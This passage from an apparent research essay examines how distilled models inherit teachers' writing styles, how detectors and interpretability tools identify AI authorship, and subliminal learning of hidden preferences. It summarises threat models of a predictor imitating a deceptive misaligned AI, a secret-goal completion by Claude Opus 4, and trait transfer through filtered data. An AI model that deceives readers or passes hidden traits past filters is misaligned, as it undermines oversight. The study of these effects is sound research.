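Another test looked for o1's unusually frequent use of special characters. It compared how well a model predicted o1's text as written and with every special character spelled out as a code. Models known to have been trained on o1's outputs showed a gap of 0.06 to 0.07. R1's gap was 0.94, more than ten times as large, which should raise doubts about the comparison. The reference for R1 was a much older base model, and the choice of reference greatly affects the result. For the larger GPT-OSS model, the gap was 0.83 compared with GPT-2 but 0.32 compared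 with the smaller GPT-OSS.

The researchers call these case studies preliminary. One researcher works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research and is in a dispute with DeepSeek, so independent replication of the R1 case study would be especially useful.

### Allowing for models that resemble everyone

Jang and colleagues returned to grammatical patterns, which require only text. Their method, SCOUT, works as follows:

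1. The student and all candidates answer the same prompts, usually 200. A program tags the first 2,000 characters of each answer and counts sequences of three to five tags.
2. It averages each candidate's counts into a profile and discards the 15% of patterns that differ least between candidates.
3. It measures the distance $D$ between the student's answers and each profile.
4. It adjusts this distance for how close the other candidates are to the same profile, and picks the candidate with the lowest score.
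5. If that score isn't far enough below the next one, SCOUT abstains.

Leaving aside some details, the adjusted score for student $S$ and candidate $T_k$ is

$$Z(S, T_k) = \frac{D(S, T_k) - \text{average of } D(T_j, T_k) \text{ over the other candidates}}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the other candidates' distances. Say a student is 0.40 from Claude's profile and 0.35 from ChatGPT's. If the other candidates are on average 0.60 from Claude but 0.40 from ChatGPT, and both spreads are 0.10, the scores are −2.0 for Claude and −0.5 for ChatGPT. SCOUT picks Claude even though ChatGPT is nearer, because nearly everyone is near ChatGPT. This corrects for a weakness of the test that assigned most of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

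Jang and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of 19 students, one trained on mathematics and one on conversation. "Found" means that a method identified the right teacher on both sets of prompts, and "false" means that it identified another model as the teacher after the real one had been removed. The thresholds here came from students with other base models.

| Method | Mathematics, found | Mathematics, false | Conversation, found | Conversation, false |
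|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-sequence classifier | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Comparison with earlier version | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The second row is somewhat worse than the results Rawat and colleagues reported for their own method, so some of SCOUT's lead may depend on who runs the test. Also, although none of the 19 students was falsely accused, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 15%.

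SCOUT's best result is on models that were trained further after distillation. It traced all 12 public descendants of two R1-trained Qwen models back to R1, on both mathematics and conversation, while the other methods mostly failed on conversation. However, all 12 had the same teacher, and SCOUT had to choose one of ten candidates, so this didn't test whether it can abstain.

The conversation results also depend on how many patterns SCOUT discards. On one of the two sets of prompts, it traced all 12 models when it discarded 10% or 15% of patterns, but only one when it discarded none or 25%. At 25%, it also falsely accused at least 13 of the 19 mathematics students. Jang and colleagues describe 10% to 15% as a stable range, and it worked across their experiments. But an investigator testing new candidates has no students with known teachers to confirm that the range still applies.

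SCOUT had the most trouble when the candidate teachers were closely related. It picked R1 for all seven known students of R1 when the other nine candidates were unrelated or distantly related. After the researchers added six more models trained on R1's outputs to the candidates, it picked R1 for only one student. The method that uses an earlier version still got six right. Text alone is often enough to identify the group of related models a student learned from, but not the specific model within that group.

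### Separate lineages or a blend?

If each student model kept its teacher's habits, AI writing would split into separate styles inherited from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and R1. Some evidence supports this. In the 13 series of public models that Jang and colleagues studied, the teacher's patterns appeared after distillation and were still detectable after every later stage of preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

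Traces of a teacher's style don't easily survive training on another model's answers. In another experiment, the researchers continued training small students on 800 answers from a second model. SCOUT attributed 29 of 36 students to the second teacher after 80 answers, and all 36 after 200. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 answers, SCOUT identified the first teacher no more often than chance by the end, even with the second teacher removed from the candidates. A large commercial model would probably need more than a few hundred examples to change its style, but the result makes a switch like the one Paech suspected plausible. It also means that a model's style is a poor record of its training history. If a company trained on Claude's answers first and its own model's answers last, little of Claude's style might remain.

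Developers may also use several teachers at once. Dream-7B, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, was trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its sentence patterns then moved toward both. Jang and colleagues don't report whether they also moved toward those of other assistants, such as Llama or Gemma, so some of the movement may just reflect learning to write like an assistant.

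In theory, a student trained on a mixture shouldn't simply average its teachers. To predict the next token as well as possible, it should weight each teacher's prediction by how likely that teacher is to have written the answer so far:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \sum_k P(k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \, p_k(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If one teacher opens with "## Step 1" and the other with "Alright, so I have", the student's first few words should determine which teacher's style it continues in. If the teachers differ by only 0.02 nats per token, as in the earlier example, the odds favoring one teacher over the other are typically still below 3 to 1 after 50 tokens, so the student would mix their habits for much of a short answer. Jang and colleagues averaged over 200 prompts, so their figures can't show whether Dream-7B alternates between two styles or blends them.

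Rewriting also makes the source model harder to identify. In the Shanghai project, o1 wrote the answers and GPT-4o mini translated them, so the translated half probably has o1's structure and GPT-4o mini's wording. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know which model their method would identify in such a case.

Whether a student alternates between teachers or blends them, it keeps the habits they share better than the habits that distinguish them. Suppose three teachers contribute equally, and each has one habit of its own that appears in 60% of its answers and 5% of the others'. All three also share a habit that appears in 60% of their answers. A student that matches the mixture will show each teacher's own habit in about 23% of its answers and the shared habit in 60%. Real teachers share habits too, such as the frequent dashes and longer words that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all added to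 people's stories, and some teachers have probably learned from one another. Mixing teachers should therefore make a student harder to trace without making its writing much less like AI writing in general.

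## Would a text predictor learn AI writing as the work of one author?

When a developer trains a model on the outputs of several chatbots, the habits those chatbots share survive, and a base model could use them to recognise that a chatbot wrote a text. By August 2026, about a quarter of the web pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample contained AI-written text, and a model that can tell what kind of writer produced the start of a page will predict the rest better. A base model might group all chatbots into one author type, a set of writers it treats alike when inferring who wrote a text. It might also distinguish between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as it presumably does between famous novelists.

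### Why the inferred author matters

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor that estimates what text comes next, given everything it can infer about where the text came from. The paper compares the model's training data to pictures from a camera that shows only part of the world. Predicting the next picture requires some estimate of what is outside the frame, which for text includes who is writing and why. A prompt is then evidence, and the model's answer is an estimate of what would follow in a world where someone had written that prompt.

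This becomes a problem when people ask for work that no human could do. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, if a user asks for a complete solution to making AI systems safe, a predictor may infer that only an AI could have written one. If that AI might be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), the predictor may write what a misaligned AI would, such as a false solution meant to manipulate its readers. The predictor can do this without being as capable as the AI it imitates or having seen an example of one.

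This could happen even if misaligned AI seems very unlikely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a powerful deceptive AI existing and publishing such a document, and 1 in a million to people producing it by the date in the prompt. Leaving other authors aside, the odds are 100 to 1 that the deceptive AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the probability of such an AI already existing limits what people can safely ask for. They suggest prompts that make an AI author less likely, for example by describing a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, but they find drawbacks in every remedy they consider. Feeding a model's answers back into it makes the problem worse, because the model then continues text that an AI did write.

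Hubinger and colleagues also report an early sign that models make this kind of inference. When text-davinci-002, the predecessor of Alpaca's teacher, completed the sentence "This article was written by" at the end of its own short article about AI, it wrote "an AI writer". At the beginning of the article, it gave the name Sophia. The researchers suggest that the article's style may have changed the answer. But OpenAI had tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to mention an AI, and the researchers got different outputs when they tried again later. Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so the name may not have referred to a person.

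In the chess example, the quality of the work points to an AI author. Style can also point to one, even when the request is ordinary, because a long conversation already contains many of the model's own answers and users sometimes polish their prompts with a chatbot. How much this matters depends on which other writers the predictor puts in the same group, and on whether a tuned assistant still works like a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that it does after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

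### A general type and particular models

An ideal predictor would average over author types just as a student of several teachers should average over its teachers, except that the authors now include people. It weights the prediction $p_k$ of each type $k$ by the probability that this type wrote the text so far, which depends on the type's starting probability $P(k)$ and on how well it predicted the earlier tokens:

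$$P(k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \propto P(k) \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} p_k(y_s \mid y_1, \dots, y_{s-1}).$$

A real model needn't carry out the calculation explicitly, but training rewards it for making similar predictions.

In an invented example, one of two AI models wrote a text. The general AI type has an average advantage of 0.1 nats per token over the human type, and the model that wrote the text has the same advantage of 0.02 nats over the other model as in the earlier examples. After 50 tokens, with equal starting probabilities, the odds are $e^{5}$, or about 148 to 1, that the author is an AI, but only $e^{1}$, or about 2.7 to 1, that it is the right one of the two. The table starts from a 50% chance of a human author and 25% for each model:

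| Tokens read | AI against human | Right model against the other | Human author | Right model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 12% | 53% | 35% |
| 50 | 148 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.7% | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | 22,000 to 1 | 7 to 1 | almost 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 300 | over a trillion to 1 | 400 to 1 | almost 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A predictor can therefore learn a general type of AI writer, with particular models as subtypes. It would rely on the general type for the first hundred tokens or so, when the text shows that an AI is writing but not which one. After several hundred tokens, it would rely mostly on what it has learned about the particular model. If the training data contained little or nothing by that model, the general type would remain the best guide however long the text was.

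The odds also depend on how common AI writing is among similar pages. If 24% of them were AI-written, the odds after 50 tokens would be about 47 to 1 instead of 148 to 1. If only one in a thousand were, a human author would still be more likely. Individual texts also vary around the average, so about 6% of 50-token AI texts would look more like the human type, under the same rough assumptions as for classifiers.

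A small model might learn only the general type. When two author types differ slightly, a predictor that always blends them evenly loses about a quarter of the average advantage on each token. Failing to separate AI from human writing would therefore add about 0.025 nats per token to the loss, and failing to separate the two AI models would add about 0.005. Learning the first distinction would reduce the loss five times as much, so a model with limited capacity should learn it sooner.

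All of this depends on the size of the gap between AI and human writing, and I chose 0.1 nats only for illustration. The gap would be smaller if the human texts were encyclopaedia articles or company brochures than if they were forum posts. A predictor might even group chatbots with the people who write those articles and brochures.

### Detectors trained on one model

AI-text detectors can partly test whether a common type exists. Researchers train a classifier to separate one model's writing from human writing, then try it on text from models that weren't in its training data. If it still works, the models' writing must share features that set it apart from the human texts.

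*Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained classifiers on ChatGPT's answers from HC3 and tested them on five open models from the Llama, Qwen and TinyLlama families. On HC3's questions, a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa gave a random AI text a higher score than a random human one between 97.6% and 99.3% of the time for all five models, compared with 50% for guessing. McGovern and colleagues' classifier, trained on older models, did far worse on model families it hadn't been trained on, but most of those models weren't chat assistants.

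Changing the questions lowered scores more than changing the model did. Another classifier, built on DeBERTa, scored only 0.499 to 0.607 on answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, whichever model had written the answers. It may have learned more about how the human answers in HC3 were written than about how AI models write. For instance, if those people were careless about spelling, any correctly spelled text would look like ChatGPT's to the classifier.

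*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that a detector trained on ChatGPT's text could detect text by ChatGLM, a Chinese model, more easily than ChatGPT's own. This would make sense if the models differ from human writing in the same direction, some more than others, as Claude and Gemini did when they rewrote people's stories.

Other results give weaker support to the idea that AI writing is a single type. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), detectors trained on one GPT model's essays worked well on several other GPT models, but this shows only that models from one company resemble each other. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers on text from models absent from their training data. One missed 23.25% of GPT-5.2's texts and the other missed 3.42%. The test contained no human writing, so the second classifier's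 low miss rate could partly reflect a tendency to label everything as AI-written.

Before training their detectors, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, removed the most obvious clues (headings, list markers, asterisks and openings such as "Certainly!") from 504,000 texts by seven models. The detectors were almost perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but much less accurate when conditions such as the prompt, model or subject changed. The researchers then compared these changes in accuracy with 80 linguistic features. Some, such as passive voice, were closely related to accuracy in particular settings, but none explained every case.

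AI writing can be a common type without a universal feature, since a group can have many typical features that no member shows all the time. A detector's failure on a new model is weaker evidence against a shared style than its success is for one. A detector can learn any feature that separates the human and AI texts in its training data, so it may rely on words that one model uses often and miss habits that all the models share. A base model is trained on text by many chatbots, which gives it more opportunity to learn the shared habits.

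But the detectors learned from texts labelled "human" or "AI", which trained them to treat AI writing as one class. A base model gets no such labels, so the detector results show only that a base model could form a general AI type.

### What happens inside a model

Researchers can look for author types in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, converts the activations $x$ into a longer list of features $h$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original as $\hat{x}$. Its training minimises

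$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. The resulting features tend to be easier to interpret.

*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added up such features over whole texts processed by Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained classifiers on the totals and looked for the features that best identified AI text in each domain and from each model. These classifiers can show that the activations contain information about authorship, but not that the model uses it to predict the next word. The researchers therefore also changed individual features and examined how the model's own writing changed, which is a better test of what a feature does.

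In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the character a model adopts when it writes. They asked tuned versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, poet and ghost, using five instructions for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and calculated the main directions in which the roles differed.

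The most important direction was very similar in all three models. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models, while agreement on the other directions was weaker. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were toward one end of the main direction, bards and ghosts were toward the other, and the models' default assistant was close to the consultants' end. Assistants from three companies therefore seem to have much the same place among possible characters, although some agreement was likely because the researchers gave every model the same roles and questions.

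Lu and colleagues then looked for this direction in base models. From the tuned versions, they calculated an "Assistant Axis", the difference between a model's activations as the default assistant and its average activations across roles. They added it to the activations of the Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B base models while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. They conclude that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that it becomes associated with AI later, during tuning.

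This suggests that a base model may represent a chatbot's manner as a polite professional's rather than a machine's. The result is less informative about newer base models, since the two tested date from 2024, when the web contained much less AI text. The axis also came from tuned models, so it could miss a separate direction for AI authors in the base models. And the sentences began in the first person and didn't mention computers, which favours human speakers.

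In another test, they had the Gemma base model read role-play answers written by its tuned version. The main directions along which the roles differed were nearly identical in the two models, so the base model could evidently tell a consultant's manner from a ghost's. But an AI had written all the answers, so the test couldn't show whether the base model separates AI authors from human ones.

The best behavioural evidence comes from tuned models. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could usually tell which of the three leading companies' models had written a text, even for models released after it, so it has something like an author type for each company. But they asked it directly for the author's name, and a model may be able to name the author without using that knowledge when it continues a text.

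The evidence for a general AI type in base models is therefore indirect. A more direct experiment would give a base model the opening of an answer by Claude, then test whether habits peculiar to ChatGPT become more likely than they do after an equally polished human opening. If so, the model would be treating the two chatbots as related. In the invented example above, the probability of the wrong AI model rises from 25% to 35% over the first 20 tokens, then falls to 0.2% by token 300. A predictor that has learned both a general type and particular models should show the same rise and fall, while one that has learned only a general type would not show the fall.

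### Would one AI's traits carry over to the rest?

A shared type would matter most for AI systems about which the predictor knows little. Suppose it has seen $n$ answers by a particular model, and a share $f$ of them show some trait. Among AI models in general the share is $F$. A simple estimate for the particular model is

$$\frac{n f + m F}{n + m},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the predictor relies on the general type. Let $m$ be 20 and let 40% of AI answers show the trait. After five answers without the trait, the estimate for this model is still 32%. After 500, it is about 1.5%.

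A new assistant has no answers in the text used to pretrain it, so $n$ is zero and its base model can draw only on other authors. Base models that call themselves ChatGPT show how an assistant could get its name this way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it gets its character this way too. In their account, a base model learns to imitate many characters, and tuning selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The model learns early in tuning that this character is an AI, so it draws on the real and fictional AIs in its pretraining text.

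Marks and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 4. They began its private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that Anthropic's tuning would have encouraged this goal. Because the prompt had already supplied the idea of a secret, the example shows only that the model drew a plausible goal from such writing, not that Claude had that goal.

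They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who changed how often the pretraining data described AIs behaving badly or well. The tuned assistant behaved worse after training on more descriptions of bad behaviour and better after more descriptions of good behaviour. This is fairly direct evidence that a new AI can pick up traits that its training data attributes to AIs in general. But these texts described how AIs behave, and most AI writing on the web is about other things.

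A model trained to imitate an author's wording can also pick up the author's other traits, at least for some kinds of author. Marks and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. Training on the bird names had apparently made the model more likely to write as if it were in that period. By the same logic, training on a chatbot's phrasing could make a model adopt beliefs or aims that it associates with chatbots.

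There are good reasons to doubt that this effect would be large. Old bird names and old political facts occur together in old books, so a text predictor has learned to predict one from the other. AI style will lead it to particular dispositions in the same way only if the two occurred together in its training text. Most AI-written web pages are probably advertisements, summaries and advice, and an author type based on them would be more bland than dangerous. Human writers created most of the frightening AIs in novels, and those characters seldom talk like ChatGPT.

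Style can also be strong evidence that an AI wrote something but weak evidence about that AI's goals. Suppose a text predictor estimates that 1% of AI-written pages and 0.1% of human-written pages manipulate their readers. If it starts with a 24% chance that a page has an AI author, it would put the probability of manipulation at about 0.3%. If 50 tokens in an AI's style then raise the chance of an AI author to 98%, the probability of manipulation triples to about 1%, which is still small. A request for work beyond human ability is different because it may also change which kinds of AI are likely to be the author.

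A text predictor also predicts better if it distinguishes between models that behave differently. If one chatbot refuses a certain request and another complies, the average of the two is a poor prediction for either. Developers also adjust such behaviour directly during tuning. Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs did pick up its refusals along with its style, but those outputs contained refusals, so the models could have learned to refuse without inferring anything about AI authors.

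### A test with hidden traits

An experiment on what its discoverers call subliminal learning helps to separate style from disposition. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass on a preference through text that has no visible connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

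1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the cat much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. Their explanation depends on the shared starting point. In a simplified version, the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that produces the love of cats. If $J$ describes how a model's answers to the number prompts change with its weights, then the teacher's answers differ from the student's by about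 $J\Delta$. A small training step toward the teacher's answers changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^\top \left( \eta J^\top J \Delta \right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the change that made the teacher love cats, and usually moves some way toward it, even though it is trained only on numbers. An unrelated student has different weights, so the same change may have nothing to do with cats.

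If students had instead inferred that a cat-loving AI wrote the numbers, an unrelated student should have been able to infer this too. The original result suggests that most of the effect comes from the match between the models' weights. Style can spread without such a match, since Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues. So two models can learn a teacher's style without learning all of its preferences.

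Later studies have made the boundary less sharp. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small base models that differed in their starting weights, the order or content of their training data, or their design. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
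|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every group, so a common starting point isn't necessary. But transfer between unrelated models was usually weak, and the last column leaves out the students that didn't exceed the controls. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a related student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Before training, the Llama student hadn't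 named the cat in any of 1,000 answers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap. Researchers can make a model favour an animal by adding a particular direction to its activations. This also makes the model better at predicting the numbers that a teacher model with the same preference wrote, so training on those numbers pushes a related student in that direction. In a different model, adding that model's own direction for the same animal improves these predictions less reliably, so training reinforces the direction less.

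Lists of numbers have little style, so they are an imperfect test of what a student picks up from a chatbot's prose. *Beyond Owls* (2026) comes closer to ordinary distillation. Researchers took a version of Qwen3.6 that was better at counting letters and had it answer instructions from Alpaca's dataset. A student trained on these answers and based on the same model improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in another set-up. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. Letter counting is a skill rather than a disposition, but this is good evidence that an unrelated student can learn from a teacher's general answers without picking up everything that distinguishes the teacher.

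Preferences can pass between unrelated models more easily through prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural text. Prose can contain hints that a filter misses, such as a favourable tone toward related subjects, and any model can learn from those. A developer who trains a model on another chatbot's answers therefore can't assume that it will learn only their style. But when a preference passes this way, the model learns it from the content of the answers, so other text in the same style might not transmit it.

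Nief and colleagues also tested whether a preference learned under one AI's name appears under another. They trained a Qwen model, the student, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before each example, an instruction told the student that it was ChatGPT. In the clearest case, the preference became tied to that instruction. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the same instruction preceded the question, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. With no instruction, it mentioned them in 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% before training.

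Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, since it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model. The dependence on the instruction may also be limited to hidden signals, because the student could have learned to respond to the instruction's exact words rather than the identity they describe. Even so, the student was an AI assistant under both names, and the preference it learned under one didn't carry over to the other.
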